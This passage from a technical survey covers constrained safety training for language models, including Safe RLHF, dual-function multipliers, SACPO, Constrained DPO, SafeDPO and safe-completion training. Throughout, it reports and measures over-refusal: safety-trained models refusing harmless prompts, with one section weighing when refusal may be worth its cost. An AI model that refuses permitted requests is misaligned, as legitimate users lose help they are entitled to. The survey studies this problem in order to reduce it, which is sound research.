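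The helpfulness scores would probably not have revealed the problem. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* points out that Safe RLHF's evaluation used the same red-team prompts for helpfulness and safety, which tends to make safe models look helpful. In early experiments with this kind of evaluation, Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety got higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought they deserved. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of general instructions, and used 83 red-team prompts only for safety.

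Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, retested the Beaver models in this way, using 4,488 red-team prompts from 66 categories to measure safety and AlpacaEval to measure helpfulness. Of the existing models they tested, only Beaver-v2 was safe enough in every category, but on ordinary prompts it was less helpful than Alpaca-7B, the model it started from. Beaver-v2 was trained in the round that made the budget stricter and removed most of the imitation term's weight, which may have made it more cautious. Beaver-v3 had the same budget and an even weaker imitation term but wasn't safe in every category, so these settings can't be the whole explanation.

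A low helpfulness score can also come from poor answers, so it is only indirect evidence of over-refusal. Tran and colleagues found more direct evidence in models they trained on stored comparisons, first for helpfulness and then for safety. These models sometimes refused harmless prompts, especially after strong safety training. To find out why, the team gave them prompts made of random tokens and compared their next-word predictions before and after safety training. Safety training had made negative words that typically begin a refusal more likely, and the effect grew with the weight on safety. Random tokens contain nothing to refuse, so the models had partly learned to refuse regardless of the prompt. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such words didn't eliminate the bias.

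*Certifiable Safe RLHF* comes closer to measuring the problem because it counts answers that are both safe and helpful. But most of its prompts are meant to draw out harmful answers, and a refusal may be the best available response to them.

### Tests for over-refusal

Several tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, OKTest and the newer FalseReject also contain harmless requests that look harmful. The results below all come from other kinds of safety methods, so they show how the tests work in practice but not how often a model trained under a harm limit refuses such requests.

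*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) reports that adding a safety module raised false refusals on XSTest from 14.8% to 16.4%, or from 37 prompts to 41. That increase is too small to conclude much about the module. On 913 prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) found false refusal rates of 1.33% (12 prompts) for the base Mistral-7B model and 1.86% (17 prompts) for its own safety-trained model.

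Tests of how often a model refuses harmless prompts can give conflicting results. In *STAR-S* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B refused 15.33% of the harmless prompts in OKTest and 10.40% of those in XSTest. A prompting method lowered the OKTest rate to 13.33% but raised the XSTest rate to 12.40%, so the average stayed the same. Results also depend on the starting model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) found only marginal differences between defences on Qwen3, which already had strong safety training. A test of constrained training should therefore report refusals before and after training.

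*Dialectics of Alignment* detects refusals by comparing the beginning of each response with a list of standard refusals, so it misses cases where the model politely changes the subject. This may partly explain its low refusal rates on OR-Bench, although the base model may simply have had little training in refusing.

### Adding a price for refusing

One remedy is to maximise safety instead and keep helpfulness above a floor, as in a 2026 experiment covered in the next section. A model that refuses everything then violates the constraint. But if the floor applies to average helpfulness, excellent answers to easy prompts can offset unnecessary refusals, just as very safe responses can offset harmful ones under a limit on average harm. The floor also protects helpfulness only on the kinds of requests used to measure it in training.

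A more common remedy is to include harmless prompts and reward the model for answering them well. Kim and Kumar do this to stop a model that reasons before it answers from collapsing into strict refusals. On harmless prompts, they reward the model only for helpfulness. On harmful prompts, they reward it for a safe final answer and add a capped reward for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning.

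Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and compliance among open models of its size and class. The closest competitor, TARS, was also trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, but it refused more harmless requests. Mixing prompts may therefore prevent a collapse without eliminating over-refusal. The harmless prompts were standard instruction-following tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much harmless prompts that look harmful would have helped. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) has a useful design for studying this. It compares training on refusals alone with training on mixed data, and tracks refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately throughout training.

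*Every Sample Counts* (2026) adds a separate constraint on over-refusal. The method fine-tunes a model on helpful answers to harmless instructions, while requiring a high probability of refusal on unsafe prompts and a low probability on every safe prompt. Because the limit applies to each safe prompt separately, good answers to other prompts can't compensate for an unnecessary refusal. But developers have to decide in advance which training prompts are safe, and ambiguous requests are the hardest to classify.

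Researchers can also correct a model after training. Tran and colleagues measured the average shift in their model's word predictions at each of the first 20 positions in a response, using 500 random prompts, and subtracted that shift whenever the model generated text. The model's win rate for helpfulness against Alpaca-7B rose from 59% to 67%, and the model stayed about as safe as before. Some responses lost their opening refusal but remained unhelpful, so the bias towards certain words was only part of the problem.

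### Scoring the output: safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in what OpenAI's safety training rewards. It illustrates the old approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to either comply or refuse, answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the more suspicious one. The model's response depended on the apparent intent of the request, although the danger came from the information in the answer.

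In safe-completion training, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is then h × s, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h is higher for a response that does the task or helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

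Some invented scores show how this works:

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| General answer without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Slightly too detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A curt refusal no longer scores well, because safety is capped at 1 and a refusal gets no extra credit for being safer than a safe answer. But the product can still favor a response that breaks the policy, as in the last row, where the gain in helpfulness outweighs a mild violation. How strictly the model follows the policy therefore depends on how steeply s falls in borderline cases.

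Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each prompt. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which seem legitimate but could help someone cause harm. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activities.

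Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a hard refusal 1 point and a response with safety education 2. Benign prompts are a better test of over-refusal, and on those the gain was small but statistically significant.

In a separate test, three to five people reviewed each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

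| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

This is good evidence that people prefer an output-based approach on sensitive requests and that it doesn't have to reduce safety, but weaker evidence about false refusals, because it doesn't measure how often each model refused a harmless prompt. Another test used 620 biology prompts, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. Helpfulness rose by about half a point in the controlled comparison, with no loss of safety, but that average combines better answers to harmless prompts with better refusals of dangerous ones.

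### When over-refusal may be worth its price

Some over-refusal may be acceptable if the harm is severe enough. Suppose a harmful answer does D units of damage when the person asking is malicious, while a refusal does V units of damage to a legitimate user. If a share p of the people who send a given request are malicious, refusing is better when pD > (1 − p)V. If D is twice V, refusing is better only when more than a third of them are malicious. If D is a thousand times V, one in a thousand is enough, and almost all of the people refused will have a good reason to ask.

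Even researchers who want to reduce refusals accept part of this argument. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues grant that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts, but treat it as a problem because it makes a model less transparent and helpful. Yuan and colleagues consider a strict boundary appropriate for early models that could not reason about a request. OpenAI's newer policy still requires the model to refuse when a user states a harmful intention, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

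The calculation assumes that the model must either answer fully or refuse. A general answer can give legitimate users much of what they need while leaving out the details that make D large. It can also limit the damage when the model makes a mistake. In the biology test, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

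## Computing the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier while training the language model, so the two can oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it. The reference model, the reward and cost models, β and the budget determine the right multiplier, and all of them are available before training. Huang and colleagues therefore compute the multiplier first and then train the language model once with that value.

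### The dual function

For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is the exact solution π_λ from the background section. With r − λc as the score, its KL-penalised objective on a prompt is β log Z_λ(x), so inserting π_λ into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β · E_x[log E_ref[exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β)]] + λb.

This is the dual function. E_x averages over prompts, and E_ref averages over the reference model's responses to one prompt. The intractable sum Z_λ(x) is the inner average, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from the reference model.

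D(λ) is never lower than the best KL-penalised reward achievable within the budget, because the Lagrangian adds a bonus for policies under budget. If some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the budget, the minimum of D equals that best reward, and the λ that minimises D is the correct multiplier λ*.

Differentiating D gives its slope:

D′(λ) = b − E_x[E_ref[c · exp((r − λc)/β)] / E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]].

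The fraction is the average cost under π_λ, so the slope is the budget minus the average cost. The second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so D is convex and the average cost never increases as λ rises.

In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1 and a budget of zero, the function looks like this:

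| Multiplier λ | D(λ) | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | −2.46 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | −1.09 | 7.4 |
| 0.357 | 1.81 | 0.00 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2.60 | +1.95 | 1.3 |

The minimum, 1.81, is the value of the full objective at the constrained solution. Newton's method, which computes each step by dividing the slope by the curvature, starts at 0 and moves to 0.42, then 0.35, then 0.357.

With a real model, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them once. For any trial λ, the developer then weights the responses to each prompt in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β) and computes the weighted average cost. If this average is over budget, λ needs to be higher. Trying a different λ, budget or β takes only arithmetic on the stored scores, whereas Safe RLHF needs new responses from the current model for every update of the multiplier.

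### One-shot training, with and without scoring models

Huang and colleagues require the trained model's average safety score (the cost with its sign reversed) to exceed the reference model's by at least a set margin. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the difference between the two averages, so the cost model doesn't need a meaningful zero. But this constraint only requires improvement, so a model trained from a very harmful reference model can satisfy it and still be harmful.

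The first version, MoCAN, uses a reward model r and a cost model c. After computing λ*, it randomly picks a winner from each pair of responses, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by r − λ*c. It then trains the language model on these artificial preferences with DPO.

The second version, PeCAN, is for developers who have human comparisons but no scoring models. It first trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons. For each model, β log(π/π_ref) then replaces the missing score, as in DPO's derivation, and the unknown constants cancel in the margin. The remaining steps are the same as in MoCAN, so PeCAN needs three training runs instead of one.

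The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. The team used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to predict how much each of eight multipliers would improve the average safety score, then trained a model with each multiplier.

| Multiplier | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
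| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted. The same cost model produced the predictions and the measurements, so the comparison is a good test of the calculation but not of how safe people would find the answers.

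With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, MoCAN gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than Beaver-v1 or DPO trained on either objective alone. The dual function probably contributed little to this result, because the trade-off curve comes from training with eight fixed weights, which a developer could do without it. The dual function adds a forecast of the margin each weight will produce.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues found that its log-probabilities were less reliable than the scoring models at predicting which response people would prefer.

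Each model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU, while a round of Safe RLHF took about the same time on eight. Part of the difference comes from using DPO and training only a small set of added parameters.

### Why rare responses matter

Sampling from the reference model can give a poor estimate of the inner average. At β = 0.1, the value in these experiments, the weights rise so steeply with r − λc that the best one or two samples for each prompt largely determine the estimate. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million but scores two points higher than all the others. It contributes exp(20)/1,000,000, or about 485, times as much to the true average as the other responses combined, but 128 samples would almost certainly miss it.

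Small samples also tend to make the multiplier too large. With only one response per prompt, reweighting can't change the average cost, so any budget below the reference model's cost looks impossible. With a few responses, the cost can fall only to that of the safest one, so strict budgets seem harder to meet than they are. Huang and colleagues saw this bias with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins.

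The accuracy of these predictions is somewhat surprising, because reweighting 128 samples can't represent a policy that relies on responses too rare to appear among them, and the ideal policy at β = 0.1 may well do so. A few epochs of DPO may not move a real model all the way to the ideal policy either, in which case the two errors would partly cancel.

### Returning to iteration

Even a perfect estimate of D gives the right multiplier only for the ideal policy π_λ, which a network can only approximate. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that for every possible policy, some setting of the network's parameters matches the policy's probabilities and its KL divergence from the reference model to within an error ν.

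They prove that the minimum of the network's own dual function differs from the ideal constrained optimum by at most a constant times ν. The guarantee for the resulting model is weaker, because its KL-penalised reward and average cost can each be off by an amount of order √ν. For small ν, reducing ν to a quarter of its value therefore only halves this error bound.

The theory covers both one-shot training and an iterative method that Zhang and colleagues propose, but the evidence that iteration is better comes only from experiments. If the two methods end with similar multipliers, the bound on the constraint error is at least twice as large for the iterative method.

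The iterative method starts from the one-shot multiplier and trains the model with DPO for one epoch. It then samples 64 responses from the new model to each of 600 prompts, measures the actual safety gain and adjusts λ accordingly. Training continues for four epochs in total. This is close to ordinary primal-dual training, except that the multiplier changes only between epochs and has a good starting value. A run takes about six hours on eight GPUs, about 150 minutes longer than one-shot training.

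Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF data, again starting from Alpaca-7B. The table gives improvements over Alpaca-7B as measured by Safe RLHF's reward and cost models.

| Required safety gain | Safety, one-shot | Safety, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
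| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The iterative method met six of the seven margins and landed an average of 0.7 points above or below its target. One-shot training met two and was off by an average of 1.5 points. Iteration wasn't always more accurate, since it overshot the largest margin by 2.4 points. The iterative results for margins of 3 and 4 are identical, including the confidence intervals, so they probably come from the same model.

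One-shot training did much worse in the tests by Zhang's group than in those by Huang and colleagues. Zhang's group required a gain of 3 but got only 0.35, whereas in the earlier tests a predicted gain of 2.82 led to actual gains between 2.5 and 3.1. Both groups used the same starting model, scoring models and β, but Zhang's group trained for four epochs instead of three and used larger batches. Such settings may affect how closely a model meets its target as much as the choice between one-shot and iterative training does.

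The iterative models were also more helpful at every margin, and usually safer. In the ideal case, changing the multiplier can't improve both scores at once, so part of the advantage must come from how the training runs went. Training a new model from the start with the iterative method's final multiplier would show how much of the gain comes from the multiplier.

A second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a LLaMA2-7B model, and separate margins for harmlessness and humor. Across 14 combinations of margins, the gains were mostly close to the targets. For example, setting both margins to 0.5 gave gains of 0.54 and 0.56. Some combinations fell short, such as 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humor, which gave 0.18 and 0.94. Helpfulness improved less with stricter margins, rising by 1.11 when both were 0.2 and falling by 0.02 when both were 1. Adjusting the multipliers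 automatically is more useful with two constraints than with one, because trying every combination of seven fixed weights for each would take 49 runs.

### A helpfulness floor on stored data

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses the dual function when the only data are stored comparisons from two sources. The sources can be two groups of people, with a minimum average reward required for one group, or two criteria such as safety and helpfulness.

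The analysis treats error in learning the scores separately from error in finding the multiplier. In the bound on lost reward, the part due to errors in the maximised score shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons, while the part due to errors in the constrained score shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the floor by the possible error in the constrained score, so that the policy it returns meets the true floor with high probability. If it can't certify that the raised floor is achievable, it returns no policy. These guarantees assume that the scores are linear functions of known features and that the algorithm can compute averages over all responses exactly.

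The experiment maximises safety while keeping helpfulness above a floor. It uses about 74,000 training and 7,000 test examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two stored responses, and the policy only assigns probabilities to those two responses. Its starting probabilities come from Alpaca-7B's length-adjusted likelihoods, and the safety and helpfulness scores are linear functions of a text embedding. Latham and Moharrami set the floor 70% of the way from the starting policy's average helpfulness score to the highest average possible with these pairs.

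On the training data, the estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006, while the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On the test data, the shortfall was zero.

With only two responses, the averages are exact and there is no language model to train, so neither main weakness of the one-shot method can appear. The drop in the training shortfall mostly confirms that the algorithm can solve a convex problem in one variable. Bisection over the same range of multipliers, from 0 to 100, would find the answer to within 0.0001 in 20 steps. The test result is more informative because it shows that the multiplier also worked for new prompts. But Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that both the floor and the results are measured in learned scores, which don't measure how helpful people would find the responses. The experiment also doesn't show whether a helpfulness floor would prevent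 over-refusal in a model that writes its own answers.

### Steering a frozen model

A developer who has computed the multiplier can also skip the training step. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LARA, which finds λ by binary search on the dual function and then uses r − λc to choose among the outputs of a frozen model. In the simplest case, best-of-N selection, the model writes 20 responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

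Chittepu and colleagues compute λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Because users' prompts may differ from these, the researchers recompute λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and cautiously use the 97.5th percentile of the results. The resampling takes about two minutes.

The computed multiplier is exact for π_λ, which picks responses at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. It is also treated as exact for best-of-N selection, but there it is an approximation, because best-of-N always picks the top candidate. The two selection methods are close when β is small compared with the differences in score and N matches the number of responses used in the calculation. With fewer candidates, the system has fewer safe responses to choose from, and the average cost may exceed the budget.

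With Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-20 selection gave these results:

| Budget | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | – |

The selection met every feasible budget. The curvature of the dual function explains the jump in the multiplier λ from 1.66 to 17.37. Lowering the budget by a small amount raises λ by that amount multiplied by β and divided by the variance of the cost. As the system concentrates on the safest candidates for each prompt, the variance approaches zero and λ rises steeply. The infeasible result at −5 applies only to 20 samples per prompt, and the same model might meet that budget with more samples or further training.

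Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is too loose to help choose a sample size. Even if β is 1 and no score or multiplier exceeds 1 in absolute value, reducing the bound's sampling-error term to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt.

Among the methods compared, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both separate reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Best-of-20 selection with LARA performed about as well as SafeDPO. Unlike SafeDPO, it doesn't train the model, but it has to generate 20 responses for every prompt a user sends.

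GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when λ increased from 0 to 0.6 or 2, although the separate scoring models scored the responses at λ = 0 as much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and multipliers, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but human ratings would be needed to tell whether people notice the effect of λ.

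LARA can also guide a model one token at a time by raising the probability of tokens that lead to a higher r − λc. The multiplier is then only a heuristic, because an exact rule would have to average over every possible continuation. Two of the three token-level methods in the experiments score unfinished responses poorly, one because its reward model was trained only on complete responses. The third, which predicts the reward still to come, did best. However, all three scored lower on helpfulness than the starting model under the separate scoring models.

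## Constrained training on stored preference data

DPO trains on stored comparisons and takes much less compute than PPO, but datasets for constrained problems rarely include the comparisons it needs. Maximising r − λc with DPO requires labels showing which of two responses has the higher r − λc. The data instead have separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and Du and colleagues point out that this blocks the usual derivation.

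A response that is both more helpful and less harmful than another has the higher combined score at every λ. When the helpfulness and harm verdicts favor different responses, the ranking depends on the size of each gap, which the verdicts don't include. In the earlier three-response example, the harmful answer has one more point of reward than the useful answer and five more points of cost, so its combined score is higher only when λ is below 0.2. It scores higher than the refusal only when λ is below about 0.43.

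Constrained DPO uses scoring models to supply judgments missing from the stored data. SACPO and Primal-Dual DPO use the helpfulness and harm comparisons in separate training stages. SafeDPO labels each response safe or unsafe instead of measuring how harmful it is.

### Constrained DPO: relabelling the pairs

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, score every stored response once with a reward model and a cost model. Each round of training then has three steps:

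1. In each pair, mark the response with the higher r − λc as the winner.
2. Train the language model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
3. Sample four responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the new model, and raise λ if their average cost is over budget or lower it if the average is under budget.

After 15 rounds, the algorithm returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the budget.

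The proof that this solves the constrained problem assumes that winners are drawn at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for r − λc. MoCAN, in the previous section, draws winners this way. Liu and colleagues save computation by always picking the higher-scoring response, which ignores the size of the gap. At λ = 0.357, the useful answer in the example leads the harmful one by 0.79 points and should win 69% of the time. Under their rule it always wins, so the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as training raises the useful answer's probability relative to the harmful one's. The result therefore depends on when training stops as well as on λ and β.

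The experiment used 15,000 pairs and a Llama-2-7B model first trained to imitate the responses in BeaverTails. The same reward and cost models labelled the training pairs and scored responses to 2,000 test prompts.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |
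| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |

The cost budget was zero, and the multiplier λ settled near 0.4, where the model just meets the budget. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method earns much more reward than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. But Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model, is almost 12 points under budget, so it is fairer to compare it with the λ = 1 model, which scores 2.5 points higher on reward and 2.2 points higher on cost. The two also had different starting models, and Beaver-v1's was Alpaca-7B.

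Many responses can have costs above zero even when the average is below zero. If costs were roughly normal, a mean of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.7 would put about 49% of responses above zero. In one of the paper's examples, the model with λ = 0.4 explains how to smuggle goods across a border.

### SACPO: one objective after the other

SACPO needs no scoring models. It runs DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and then again on the safety comparisons, with the helpful model π_r as the new reference model. This works in the ideal case because the exponential of a sum is a product:

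π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−λ c(x, y)/β) ∝ π_r(y|x) · exp(−c(x, y)/(β/λ)).

The last expression is the exact solution to a KL-penalised problem whose reward is −c, whose reference model is π_r and whose KL coefficient is β/λ. If y_s is the safer response and y_u the more harmful one, the loss for the second stage is therefore

−log σ((β/λ) · [log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − log(π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x))]).

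Safety training can also come first, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. In the three-response example with λ = 0.357, helpfulness training alone gives the harmful answer a 71% share, the useful answer 26% and the refusal 4%. Safety training alone gives them 5%, 31% and 64%. Adding the missing stage in either case gives 26%, 58% and 16%. The argument depends on the KL penalty, because other measures of distance give solutions that don't factor this way.

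*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* tested training Alpaca-7B for helpfulness first and for safety first. The two orders usually gave comparable models, but the results clearly differed when safety came first and the second stage used a coefficient of 0.01. The researchers suspect limits on what the network can represent, or errors in DPO's optimization. Another possible cause is that the second stage's loss depends on the first-stage model only through its probabilities for the responses in the second dataset. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the network from forgetting what it learned about other responses, and a small coefficient allows larger changes.

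The stages can use different algorithms and different prompts. One variant worked well using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, followed by DPO for safety. DPO followed by KTO for safety did much worse than using DPO for both stages, and the researchers have no firm explanation.

SACPO doesn't find λ. The paper's bound on how far the model can exceed its safety limit contains the factor exp(2B|λ − λ*|/β), where B bounds the size of the scores. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in λ multiplies the bound by about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. In practice, the model may exceed the limit by far less than the bound allows, but the guarantee is of little use without a good λ from another source, such as the dual function.

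In practice, the team tried a range of values for β/λ or merged models. The merged variant, P-SACPO, trains the second stage with a deliberately high λ, λ_high, that exceeds the intended value. It then averages the parameters of the resulting safer model and π_r, with weights q and 1 − q. Averaging log-probabilities instead would give exactly the ideal policy for the multiplier qλ_high. Averaging parameters only approximates this policy, but it lets a developer try several multipliers without further training.

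P-SACPO gave better trade-offs than averaging one model trained only for helpfulness with another trained only for safety. Judging by the formula, this is probably because both of P-SACPO's models contain the full helpfulness term, so averaging preserves it, whereas averaging the two single-objective models weakens helpfulness as it adds safety.

### SafeDPO: reordering pairs with safety labels

Kim and colleagues drop the multiplier and require every response to be safe. An unsafe response has a combined score of minus infinity, however helpful it is. The data already determine the order of almost every pair, since safe responses rank above unsafe ones and two safe responses keep their helpfulness ranking.

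| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the pair |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps winner and loser |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair |

One run of DPO on the resulting pairs completes the method, so SafeDPO trains a single model.

In the three-response example, the useful answer and the refusal form a safe pair. People would choose the useful answer 88% of the time, and DPO with β = 1 learns from those choices to split the probability 88 to 12. This split is the exact solution to the strict problem from the earlier section.

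The harmful and the useful answer form a mixed pair. People find the harmful one more helpful 73% of the time, but after the swap the useful one is always labelled as preferred. The loss then pushes the harmful answer's relative probability towards zero without limit. Winner-takes-all labels distort the objective of Constrained DPO, but they are correct here because the strict problem requires the harmful answer to have a probability of zero.

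Comparing two harmful answers to the same prompt provides no information about the ideal policy, because that policy gives both answers zero probability. But dropping the pair also removes the prompt from the data if it has no other responses. Dropping all such pairs would have discarded 44% of the data from Safe RLHF's first round.

The proof that SafeDPO solves the strict problem assumes the minimum probability of safe responses discussed earlier, bounded rewards, helpfulness choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and correct safety labels. It applies to the policy that exactly minimises the expected loss, so the comparisons must also cover the responses that the policy could give. A network trained on about 27,000 pairs is far from meeting these last two conditions.

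Kim and colleagues add an optional safety margin Δ. For a mixed pair, the loss becomes −log σ(u − Δ), where u is the usual DPO quantity, β times the change in the log-probability gap between winner and loser. The margin doesn't change the ideal policy, which already has an infinite gap, but training penalizes unsafe responses for longer. Values of Δ from 0 to 20 all gave high safety, while 50 reduced helpfulness.

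*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss from a finite penalty C on unsafe responses. On the original pairs, with none swapped or dropped, the loss is −log σ(u + C(s_w − s_l)), where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The method needs no comparisons under the combined objective, because the safety label gives the harm part of the score exactly. Swapping and dropping replace a very large C, which makes training unstable. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a margin of 30 worked best after swapping, and margins of 40 or more made results worse.

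### What SafeDPO gains and what it costs

On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, a cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. Across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses safe.

Five annotators also rated two responses to each of 100 prompts. They scored SafeDPO at 94.3% for safety and Safe RLHF at 93.2%, a difference of about two responses. Both scored about 50% for helpfulness, compared with 87% for the starting model. GPT-4's ratings did not show this drop, and gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score of all the methods. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators to different definitions of helpfulness.

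They also ran XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Method | Full or partial refusals, 250 safe prompts | Harmless responses, 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on pairs with a safe winner | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The second row is a control in which pairs with an unsafe winner were removed instead of swapped. Its low safety shows that most of the safety gain comes from the swapped pairs. The two SACPO models are checkpoints released by their developers, so their training also differed in other ways.

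SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, against 8 for Safe RLHF. These refusals more likely come from how the network generalises than from the strict constraint, which is Kim and colleagues' explanation. The ideal solution to the strict problem removes unsafe responses and lets the reward determine the relative probabilities of the safe ones, so it should not add refusals of harmless requests. In training, however, where the safe response in a mixed pair is a refusal, the model is pushed towards refusing with no upper limit, and this also makes refusals more likely on harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones. That fits Tran and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that safety training on stored comparisons makes typical refusal words more likely even after random text.

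### Primal-Dual DPO: a first model as the reward signal

Du and colleagues start from the exact solution for r − λc and solve it for the cost:

c(x, y) = (1/λ) · [r(x, y) − β log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log Z_λ(x)].

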